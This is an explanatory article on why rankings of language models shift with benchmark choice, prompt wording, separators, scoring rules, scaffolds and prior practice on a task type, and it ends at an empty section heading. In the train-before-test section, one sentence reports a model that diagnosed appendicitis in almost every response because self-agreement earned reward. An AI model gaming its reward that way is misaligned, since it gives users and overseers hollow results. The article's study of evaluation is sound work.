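# How rankings of language models and prompting strategies change across benchmarks, and what a single score can support

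## What is being ranked, and what does a ranking depend on?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues the text it is given. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents run on such models. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, each with a way to score the answers. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores. Developers cite their leaderboard positions when they release a model, and buyers consult leaderboards when they choose one.

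A model that ranks first on one benchmark often ranks lower on another, and the ranking on a single benchmark can change when someone rewords the instructions or marks the answers by a different rule. Yet models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others, so the rankings also have much in common. The steps between a test question and a model's rank help explain how both can be true.

### One question, from benchmark to leaderboard

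MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. One question is about how glucose enters a muscle cell. The correct answer of the four options is A, through transporter proteins called GLUT4.

The tester first inserts the question into a prompt template, the fixed text and layout that surround every question on the test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the published rules of a company that tests models independently, includes a template for questions of this kind. It first tells the model to answer the question and end with a line such as "Answer: A". The question comes next, then the four options, each preceded by its letter.

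The model breaks this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The testing software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. A setting called temperature controls how random each pick is. Artificial Analysis normally sets it to 0, the least random value, for models that answer directly, and to 0.6 for reasoning models, which write out their working first.

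The scoring method is the rule that marks a model's output right or wrong. Here the software searches the output for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If it finds none, it tries eight looser patterns in turn, such as a lone letter at the end, and it takes the last match in case the model corrected itself. An answer of A earns one point and anything else earns zero. A model's accuracy is its average score over all the questions and any repeat runs, and the ranking sorts the models by accuracy.

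There are other ways to mark the same question, and in 2023 they caused some confusion. Users had noticed that LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, scored much lower on MMLU on a public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. The company that ran the leaderboard looked into it, and Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to three software packages that all ran "MMLU":

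- The original code, from the Berkeley team that made the test, compared the probabilities of the four letters and ignored every other token.
- HELM, a package from Stanford, let the model choose from its whole vocabulary. A model whose likeliest next token was the word "Zygote" got no point, even if it rated the right letter above the other three.
- The Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

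The templates also differed slightly, for example in whether "Choices:" appeared before the options. The largest LLaMA model scored 0.636 with the original code, 0.637 with HELM and 0.488 with the Harness. EleutherAI has since changed its code to match the original.

Researchers commonly have a second language model judge whether a free-text answer means the same as the reference answer. The scoring method affects rankings as well as scores. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that rankings looked much steadier across templates with a judge than with more rigid scoring.

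### The configuration behind a score

A score therefore belongs to a configuration, which is the model together with its prompt, its settings, any software around it and the scoring method. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies, uses the related term "evaluation protocol" for the procedures of a test, from choosing questions and formatting prompts to scoring outputs. It also advises testers to record the exact model version, the company that served it and the reasoning effort, an adjustable setting for how much working a reasoning model does before it answers. More effort generally means better scores and higher costs, so one model can appear in several rows of a leaderboard.

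The prompt involves two separate choices, the template and the prompting strategy. The strategy is the general way of asking, and many different templates can implement the same one. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and no worked examples. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the question, usually five for MMLU. A chain-of-thought prompt includes a request to reason step by step before answering.

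Even simple tests have no standard setup. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, from a research institute that runs many benchmarks, compares how four widely used software libraries handle GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Each library uses a different prompt template, and only two of the four include a request to think step by step, so the libraries differ in strategy as well as wording. Their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant with only 198 questions, and repeat runs of the same setup varied about as much.

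Some parts of a configuration are easy to get wrong without noticing. Many testers reach open models through outside companies that host them. In Epoch AI's trials, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting that the testers had sent through an intermediary service, and gpt-oss performed the same at "low", "medium" and "high". A leaderboard built on those runs would have listed one configuration as three. Marking can also introduce errors. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for checking programs on a scientific coding test from 60 to 300 seconds, because the old limit had counted correct but slow programs as failures.

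An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, or harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of actions. This software lets the model work through a task in many steps, for instance by reading files, running commands and looking at the results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of an agent is a test of the harness and the model together. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software projects, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15%.

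A tester can hold everything except the model fixed, as Artificial Analysis aims to do. This makes the comparison fair in the sense that every model faces the same conditions, but the ranking could still change under other conditions. Whether it does depends on what statisticians call interaction.

### When the winner changes

Suppose two models take the same test under two prompts, with these invented scores:

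| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78 | 74 | 76 |
| Model B | 75 | 77 | 76 |
| Average | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76 |

A wins by three points under prompt 1 and loses by three under prompt 2, which is a rank reversal. The bottom row alone would suggest that the prompt hardly matters, because it makes a difference of only one point there.

The models change order because prompt 2 lowers A's score by four points and raises B's by two. A difference between models that depends on the prompt (or on the scaffold, or the benchmark) is called an interaction. The one-point average effect plays no part in the reordering, because a change that helps or hurts every model equally cannot reorder them, however large it is. If prompt 2 had lowered each model's score by one point, the scores would have been 77 and 74, and A would still have led by three.

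Only an interaction or chance can reverse an order, and an interaction does not always do so. If A scored five points more under both prompts, it would win 83 to 75 under the first and 79 to 77 under the second. Its lead would still shrink by six points, as before, but from eight to two. The order changes only when the shift is larger than the initial lead, so neighbours in a ranking trade places far more easily than models at opposite ends.

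In the MMLU confusion of 2023, two models switched places depending on the evaluation code. LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 0.637 to 0.571 with HELM but trailed it by 0.488 to 0.527 with the Harness. LLaMA lost about fifteen points between the two, and Falcon lost about four. Changing the prompt can also reverse a ranking. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's o3 Mini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Under a standard prompt, o3 Mini led by 77.1% to 76.3%, but it trailed by 78.4% to 80.6% when each model was given its best prompt.

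A lead of 0.8 points may be luck. The usual measure of luck is the standard error, which estimates how much a score would typically vary if the test had contained a different sample of similar questions. For questions marked right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. A model that gets 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3.0 points. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from about 71% to 83%. With 5,000 questions, it would run from about 76% to 78%. If the test were repeated many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over all questions of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards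 agency NIST, separates this from accuracy on the exact questions in the benchmark, which has a narrower interval because it doesn't include the uncertainty from sampling questions. Testing whether two models really differ takes a further step, since both have usually answered the same questions.

### Measuring how far two orders agree

When there are more than two models, a single number is useful for summarizing how similar two rankings are. Two such measures are common, and both range from −1 (one ranking is the reverse of the other) to 1 (the rankings are identical).

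Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho uses the difference d between each model's two ranks. For K models, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(K(K² − 1)), where Σd² is the sum of the squared differences.

Suppose one benchmark ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, D, E. The rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs of models, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Two models have each moved by one place, so the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and Spearman's rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For most purposes the two benchmarks agree closely, as most readers would infer from a correlation of 0.9, but they rank different models first. Both coefficients would be the same if D and E had swapped places instead, because neither gives extra weight to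 the top of the ranking. In a longer list, swapping the top two models lowers the coefficients even less. With twenty models, tau is 0.99 and rho is above 0.99.

The same thing happens with real scores. Hugging Face published scores for eight models under each software package. Between the HELM order and the Harness order, rho is 0.90 and tau is 0.79, but LLaMA-65B is first in one and Falcon-40B in the other. A high rank correlation is good evidence that two tests separate strong models from weak ones in much the same way, but poor evidence that they would pick the same best model.

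### The kinds of number on a leaderboard

A ranking may be based on one benchmark's score, like the accuracies above, or on a combination of several results, the simplest being an average. The main index of Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for a quarter.

An average can mislead when models have been tested on different benchmarks, because a model that wasn't tested on the hard ones would look too good. A fitted index avoids this by estimating how difficult the benchmarks are. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates their relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them, and a model rates higher if it does well on the harder ones. The index currently covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

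Ratings from votes need no answer key. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. A statistical procedure turns the votes into ratings, often called Elo scores after the system used in chess. The gap between two ratings corresponds to the chance that one model's answer beats the other's. Language models can also be the voters. Artificial Analysis has them choose between pairs of submissions in its test of long office projects. It then combines the resulting ratings with marks for specific requirements, rescales the total to between 0 and 1, and gives it a weight of 15% in the index.

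## How far do benchmarks agree about which model is better, and why do they disagree?

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI measured how strongly this holds, using results from its public database. It kept only benchmarks where every pair had at least five models in common, and computed Spearman's rho for each pair. The median was 0.73. (Epoch AI's summary counts 17 benchmarks, while its description of the analysis and Epoch AI's newsletter count 15.)

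The staff also sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other. Pairs of benchmarks from the same category had a median correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A benchmark's ranking of models therefore typically predicts rankings in other categories almost as well as it predicts rankings in its own.

These correlations can be converted into the share of model pairs that stand in the same order on two benchmarks. The conversion assumes that the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that each set of scores forms a bell curve and the two are related by a straight line with some scatter. The share is then 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the Pearson correlation, which uses the scores instead of the ranks. A rho of 0.73 corresponds to an r of about 0.75 and a share of 77%, well above the 50% expected by chance. Roughly one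 pair of models in four therefore changes order between two typical benchmarks. The share in the same order is 80% for benchmarks in the same category and 75% for benchmarks in different ones.

Many of these correlations are based on only a few models, which testers did not choose at random. Epoch AI also compared each benchmark with its own Capabilities Index and found a median correlation of 0.90, partly because the index is calculated from those benchmarks. Even so, the lowest correlation was only 0.46.

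### The leading models of September 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on Artificial Analysis' main index in early September 2026, with 53 points each. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 47. The table shows which model was ahead on five benchmarks, according to results Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 9 September. The order of Astra and Fable 5.1 on AA-Briefcase comes from an article Artificial Analysis (2026) published five days earlier. Bold marks where Astra was behind.

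| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra or Fable 5.1? | Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding and other work on a command line | Astra, 59% to 52% | Astra, 59% to 40% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business workflows | Astra | Astra, 69% to 60% |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning over professional documents | Astra | Astra, 31% to 27% |
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects lasting several weeks | **Fable 5.1** | Astra, by about 90 Elo points |
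| GDPval-AA v2 | Work tasks from 44 occupations | – | **GPT-5.6 Sol**, by about 45 Elo points |

Astra and Fable 5.1 tie on the index, but Fable 5.1 is the better choice for long office projects and Astra for command-line work. GPT-5.6 Sol trails Astra on most tests but leads it on GDPval-AA by a modest 45 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for its predecessor, which may partly explain Astra's lower score.

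The order can also change within a category. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Astra by 72% to 68% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, although Astra was 19 points ahead on Terminal-Bench. It can also change within one benchmark. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol led all models on the part that rates presentation.

Fable 5.1's results include some work by another model. Anthropic's safeguards stop the Fable models from answering certain requests, which a tester can either count as failures or pass to a second Claude model. Artificial Analysis passes them on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that with the earlier Claude Fable 5, the second model received roughly 8% of the tasks in the index, mostly science questions.

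Close rivals can differ widely on a single benchmark. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Astra scored 71% and Fable 5.1 scored 46.2%, according to results that appear alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark for tax agents. The two models' tie on the index would not have revealed this 25-point gap to a user who needed a model to read charts. Both developers have since released successors, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a Chartography score of 73.4% for the new Claude model.

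A model that is far enough ahead can rank first on every benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Claude Fable 5 led all eight industry indices that Artificial Analysis published in the summer of 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 came second in six and GPT-5.5 in the other two, but the lower ranks varied considerably. Indices of this kind can agree partly because they share components. AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience (a test of knowledge and hallucination) are part of all six capability indices listed in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

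### Why close rivals agree less

Correlations between benchmarks are high when the models differ a lot and low when they are similar, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Epoch AI gives two examples. METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

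A standard formula from psychometrics gives the size of the effect. Suppose the scores of all models on benchmarks X and Y have a correlation of 0.8. If we measure both scores in standard deviations from the mean, each has a variance of 1. The best straight-line prediction of a model's Y score is then 0.8 times its X score, and these predictions have a variance of 0.8² = 0.64. The remaining 0.36 comes from differences in Y score between models with the same X score.

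Suppose we keep only models with similar scores on X, so that the standard deviation of X falls to 30% of its original value. Its variance falls to 0.3² = 0.09 of the original, and the predictable part of Y falls to 0.64 × 0.09 = 0.058. The scatter is still 0.36, because models with the same X score differ on Y as much as before. The squared correlation is the predictable part divided by the total, 0.058/0.418 = 0.138, so the correlation is 0.37.

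In general, if the standard deviation of X shrinks to a fraction u of the original, the correlation r becomes

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

Halving the spread (u = 0.5) would lower a correlation of 0.8 to 0.55. If the correlation fell from 0.8 to 0.37, the share of model pairs in the same order on both benchmarks would fall from about 80% to about 62%.

Both correlations are correct: the 0.8 describes all models, old and new, and the 0.37 describes the few that a buyer is likely to be choosing between. Adding several years of older models to the close rivals would raise the correlation from 0.37 to 0.8 without changing how the rivals compare. The calculation assumes that the relation is linear and that the scatter is the same at every level. On a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved, the line flattens near the top, so the correlation among those models would be even lower.

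The leading models have similar scores. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that six companies each had a model scoring between 51 and 60 on its index. The Epoch AI median of 0.73 is weak evidence of how well any one benchmark would order those six models.

Range restriction makes disagreements matter more among models with similar scores, but it does not explain the scatter. Some of the scatter comes from chance in which questions a test contains. The rest comes from differences between the benchmarks and from how developers prepared their models.

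### How well a benchmark separates the models

On some benchmarks almost every model gets a similar score, so small differences decide the ranking. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, provide a clear case. They tested 21 models as judges, which means that each model saw two answers to the same request and had to choose the better one. They used three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons, and the right choice is the one that human experts made.
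- JudgeBench has 350 items in fields such as maths and coding, with labels that reflect objective correctness instead of taste.
- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each made up of a preferred answer and a rejected one.

The researchers scored the judges with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Kappa is (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the share of items on which the judge matched the label and pₑ is the share expected to match by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

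Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Eleven of the 21 models moved by at least four places between two of the benchmarks. (These figures are from the paper's results tables. Its discussion section gives Llama's rank as 19th rather than 20th and the number of such models as ten.) The rank correlation (rho), based on the published ranks, is 0.50 between MT-Bench and JudgeBench and 0.51 between MT-Bench and RewardBench, but 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench.

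One reason the benchmarks disagree is that the judges' scores are close together on MT-Bench. Their kappas range from 0.376 to 0.511, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. The 5th and 15th judges are only 0.03 apart on MT-Bench but 0.25 apart on JudgeBench. A change in kappa too small to notice on JudgeBench could therefore move a model halfway down the MT-Bench ranking. When scores are this close, the choice of statistic can also change the order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first on MT-Bench by simple agreement, with 85.1%, but fourth by kappa.

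Norman and colleagues also argue that the benchmarks measure different things, since a judge may be good at predicting what people like and bad at spotting errors. The ranks fit this explanation. If MT-Bench were only a noisier version of the other two tests, JudgeBench and RewardBench could still correlate highly, but there would be no particular reason for certain kinds of model to do better on MT-Bench. Two of the older models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, both released in 2024, rank at least ten places higher on MT-Bench than on either of the others. Two models are weak evidence, though, and the study doesn't show how much of the difference in ranks comes from each cause.

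The benchmarks disagree mostly about the middle of the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three, and Mixtral 8x22B never ranked above 19th. The ranks might be different in ordinary use, because the researchers suppressed step-by-step reasoning in the models that normally do it. Judging answers is also a different skill from writing them, so the study is better evidence about how benchmarks behave than about which of these models to use.

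### The mix of questions

Most benchmarks contain several kinds of question, and the overall score is an average weighted by the number of questions of each kind. Suppose model A answers 90% of science questions and 60% of arts questions correctly, while model B manages 80% and 75%. On a test with 80% science and 20% arts questions, A wins by 84% to 79%. With the same accuracy in each subject, B wins by 77% to 72% if only 40% of the questions are about science. The two tie when science makes up 60%.

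If A were better at both subjects, no mix of the two could put B ahead. Likewise, a model that leads in every area ranks first however a tester weights the areas.

Benchmarks vary widely in their mix of subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with about 839,000 questions, labelled by subject and skill with the help of a language model. The model's subject labels were about 87% accurate on a validation set. Questions on the humanities and social sciences make up more than half of MMLU but only about a quarter of the requests on Chatbot Arena, although people use both to gauge general ability. The Korean counterpart of MMLU is 76% science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so a model that scores lower on it than on the English version may be weaker in those subjects rather than in Korean.

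The researchers then tested how much this matters with 15 open models. Of the 105 possible pairs, 31 (29.5%) ranked one way on science questions and the opposite way on questions about art and sports. Many of these differences disappeared in the averages. Among pairs whose overall scores were within five points of each other, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the typical gap within a single subject was 4.7 points.

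In another experiment, the researchers drew 100 sets of 1,000 questions from the collection for each of four mixes: one random, one balanced by subject, and two that copied the subject proportions of existing benchmarks. A model's average score varied across the four mixes by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean. Scores can change without changing the rankings, so the researchers also compared ranks, and found statistically significant differences in 53% of the comparisons in English and 54% in Korean. With 100 simulated tests per mix, however, even a small shift in a model's typical rank can be statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that the overall shape of a leaderboard can survive such changes. The experiment is better evidence that closely ranked models change places than that weak models overtake strong ones.

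The choice of test set can change which model a buyer would pick. The researchers built test sets for particular uses and compared the rankings with those from a general set balanced by subject. On the set for an English legal chatbot, the top two models swapped places, and Qwen3-30B-A3B overtook the larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. On the set for a guide to traditional Korean arts, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B stayed first, but Mistral Small 3.2 rose to third from outside the top five.

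*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses pairwise comparisons of models to build separate rankings for combinations of language and task, and compares them with rankings from random subsets of the data. The estimated chance that one model beats another is more often close to 0 or 1 in the rankings by language and task. Pooling languages and tasks can therefore make two models look evenly matched when each is clearly better on some of them.

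Testers also deliberately change the mix of tests to keep up with better models. At its launch on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Six days later, Astra was six points ahead. The index had changed since the summer, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 59 in July, now scored 47.

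### Practice for the test

Models also differ in how much training they have had on the kind of task a benchmark uses. A developer can train a model on many questions of the same type and format as a benchmark's without training it on the test itself. This teaches the model what kind of answer the test requires. Another model with equal knowledge of the subject may lose points because it has had less training on that kind of task.

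Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed a way to remove this advantage in 2025, called train-before-test. It has three steps:

1. Collect practice questions with answers that resemble those in the benchmark, leaving out the test questions themselves.
2. Train a copy of every model on the same practice questions. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model so that it becomes more likely to produce the given answers.
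3. Test the trained copies and rank them.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied the method to rankings. The order of models often varied a good deal across related tasks, but it became more consistent once every model was trained for the task before being tested. This suggests that benchmarks disagree partly because some models are better prepared than others.

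Good practice questions are hard to find. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that the training data supplied with MMLU is largely reading comprehension, whereas the test covers general knowledge. When they trained a small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, its accuracy on 500 maths problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. A ranking that depends on which practice data is used still rests on an arbitrary choice.

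Wang and Heckel's alternative needs just one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. The model first practises on the single question and learns what a proper answer looks like. It then works on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the correct answers. It writes 32 answers to each question, and the software treats the most common one as correct and rewards the model for matching it.

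They tried this on GSM8K, which has school maths problems that ask for a number, and MathQA, which has multiple-choice maths problems. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.58 before the extra training to 0.91 after it. The rankings on GSM8K and a close variant, GSM-Plus-mini, agreed well both before and after. This is what one would expect if differences in format had caused much of the original disagreement.

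Since the second stage uses the test questions, a model might just adapt to those questions. Wang and Heckel checked this by training models on half of the 500 maths problems and comparing their scores on the two halves, which were almost the same. The first stage also proved necessary on unfamiliar material. On a benchmark of hospital cases, one model that skipped the first stage learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because it could earn the reward just by agreeing with itself.

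The amount of practice models have had can greatly change how they compare. In published results, one version of Llama 3.2 scored 0.6% on the 500 problems, while a version that other researchers had trained further scored 50%. After Wang and Heckel's procedure, the scores were 40.5% and 46.3%, so the gap shrank from 49 points to about six. Much of the apparent improvement had come from learning how to take the test. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which its developers had trained on the output of a stronger model. It kept its advantage over the model it started from, which suggests that it had gained more than familiarity with the test.

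All of this evidence comes from open models, mostly small ones. Majority voting works poorly when the answers are computer programs, because two correct programs can look different. In one trial, the procedure took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, while supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long. Outside testers cannot retrain GPT-6 Astra this way, because OpenAI has not released its weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

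A more basic objection is that train-before-test measures what a model could do after some extra training, while most people use models as their developers released them. If one model follows formatting instructions immediately and another needs hours of training first, the first is more useful to those people, and a ranking that removes the difference would mislead them. A defender of the method can reply that training for a popular benchmark helps users only if their requests resemble that benchmark. For other users, the ordinary ranking will overrate a model that owes its place to such training.

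Which ranking is more useful depends on what the buyer plans to do with the model. A hospital that wants to use a model unchanged should look at the ordinary results, preferably on cases like its own. A hospital that intends to train the model further has reason to prefer the results after practice, which can be very different. On the hospital cases, Wang and Heckel's procedure raised the score of Google's small Gemma-3-1B from 21.9% to 42.3%, and that of MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model from the same family, from 69.4% to 86%.

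## Does the wording or format of a prompt change the order of the models?

Changing the wording or format of a prompt often reorders models with similar scores, but it seldom puts a weak model above a much stronger one. For example, two templates for the same benchmark might label the options A to D or 1 to 4, or phrase the instructions differently. The amount of reordering also depends on how researchers grade the answers, and they disagree about whether the models or the grading causes it.

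Several of the experiments report Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, the share of model pairs that change order between two rankings is (1 − tau)/2.

### Findings from 2023 and 2024

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt the same and changed only details such as punctuation, spacing and capital letters. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks, mainly with open models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families. The median gap between a model's best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76.

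They also counted how often a change of format reversed the order of two models. When one model led another by at least two points under one format, it trailed by at least two points under a different format about 14% of the time. This held for LLaMA-2-13B against the much larger LLaMA-2-70B and for LLaMA-2-7B against Falcon-7B. For the first pair, both leads were statistically significant in 76% of the reversals, so chance does not explain most of them.

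In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) changed the wording as well. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and checked the results by hand, which left about 200 paraphrases per task. They tested up to 16 open models on each task. In tasks that ask for a word without a certain letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instructions raised the accuracy of Google's Flan-T5-XL by 46 points on average but lowered that of the smaller Flan-T5-large by 28.

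On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 under one paraphrase and ninth under another. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two paraphrases produced rankings with a negative tau, which means that more pairs of models changed order than kept it. These are worst cases, however. Two hundred paraphrases make nearly 20,000 pairs of paraphrases, and each model answered only 100 questions per paraphrase, so its score had a standard error of up to five points. With so many noisy comparisons, some pairs would produce very different rankings even if wording mattered little.

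The agreement among all the rankings for a task is a better guide. Mizrahi and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.27 to 0.54 on simple word tasks and 0.63 to 0.87 on harder reasoning tasks.

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) compared how different kinds of changes to MMLU affect the ranking of 11 open models. Small edits to the instructions had little effect on the ranking. When the researchers left out the subject name, or ended the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", tau stayed above 0.9, so at most two of the 55 pairs of models changed order.

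Changes to the answer options mattered much more. Shuffling the options in three subjects reduced tau to 0.564, meaning 12 pairs of models changed order, and Yi-6b fell from third place to ninth. One reason is that models tend to choose particular letters or positions, and these differ between models. Llama2-7b scored 42% on the ordinary test, 66% when the correct answer was always A, and 23% when it was always D. The scoring method also changed the ranking. Yi-6b fell to seventh or eighth when the software scored each option separately without showing the model the others.

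### A single character

A few-shot prompt needs something to separate its solved examples, usually a line break. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 characters as the separator and changed nothing else. The table shows the accuracy on MMLU with each one.

| Model | Best character | Worst character | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
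| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 39.8% | 3.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 43.4% | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 49.7% | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 73.7% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 69.3% | 8.8 |

Su and colleagues could put any of the three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma and Qwen) ahead of the other two by choosing the character. Llama-3.1-70B's worst score was higher than the best scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, and within a point of Qwen's best.

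The gap between the best and worst scores overstates how much the character usually matters. GPT-4o's score with a question mark is an outlier, about four standard deviations below its mean, and few testers would separate examples with question marks anyway. The effect also varies by benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma's score varied by 10.5 points across the same 30 characters, and Qwen's by only 1.8. Gemma ranked first with every character, since its worst score was still ten points above the best score of either small rival.

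Part of the problem seems to be that the models failed to detect where one example ended and the next began. When the researchers added a line naming the separator to the prompt, Qwen's average on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%.

### Small effects in a crowded ranking

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters from the GPT, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. The models summarised 850 European Union legal documents under three prompts. One was a generic one-line instruction, another added a role and some context, and the most specific asked for a summary in four set sections.

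The prompts had a small effect on scores but still changed the order of the models. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 across the three prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. The average tau between the rankings was 0.68, which means that about 17 of the 105 pairs of models changed order from one prompt to another. One model moved seven places. On BERTScore, which measures how closely a summary resembles a reference text, tau averaged 0.51 and the largest move was ten places.

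Small changes in score caused large changes in rank because the models in the middle had almost the same scores. A change of 0.01 or 0.02 was enough to move one of them several places, while the strongest and weakest groups stayed apart under all three prompts. The prompts also differed in content as well as wording. The most specific one described the layout of the reference summaries, which helps a model produce similar summaries.

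Rankings of creative output change similarly with the wording of the prompt. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures structural novelty in what models write, compares six wordings of its prompt. Spearman's rho between the resulting rankings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Each model wrote only ten responses for each new wording, so some of this disagreement is probably due to chance.

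### Answers that the software cannot read

A template can also lower a model's score without making its answers worse, if it leads the model to write them in a form the scoring software does not recognise. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often this happens when four open models answer questions from seven benchmarks under five templates. One template asked for only the answer, one for JSON (a structured text format that programs can read), two for labelled lines, and one for reasoning followed by an answer.

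The index is a model's accuracy under its best template minus its accuracy under its worst, averaged over the benchmarks. It was 76 points for Microsoft's Phi-4, 55 for Gemma-2-9B, 22 for Mistral-7B and 2 for Qwen-2.5-72B. A ranking of these four models could therefore depend heavily on the template.

Phi-4's accuracy was only 0.7% under the JSON template because the software could extract an answer from just 2.8% of its outputs. The template told models not to use markdown, but 85% of Phi-4's outputs began with the markdown formatting symbols for a block of code. Across the whole experiment, Mehta found that accuracy rose by about eight points for every ten-point rise in the share of answers the software could read, after allowing for average differences between models, benchmarks and templates.

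Mehta's setup probably made such failures more common because it cut off every output after 24 tokens, which is very little for a template that puts reasoning before the answer. The four models also differ greatly in size, so Qwen's steadiness may be due to its size or its training.

Whether an unreadable answer should count as wrong depends on the purpose of the test. A company whose software needs valid JSON has good reason to penalise Phi-4, although some developers now offer a setting that forces a model to produce valid JSON. Someone who wants to know which model is best at school maths would learn little from the penalty.

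### Is the sensitivity in the models or in the scoring?

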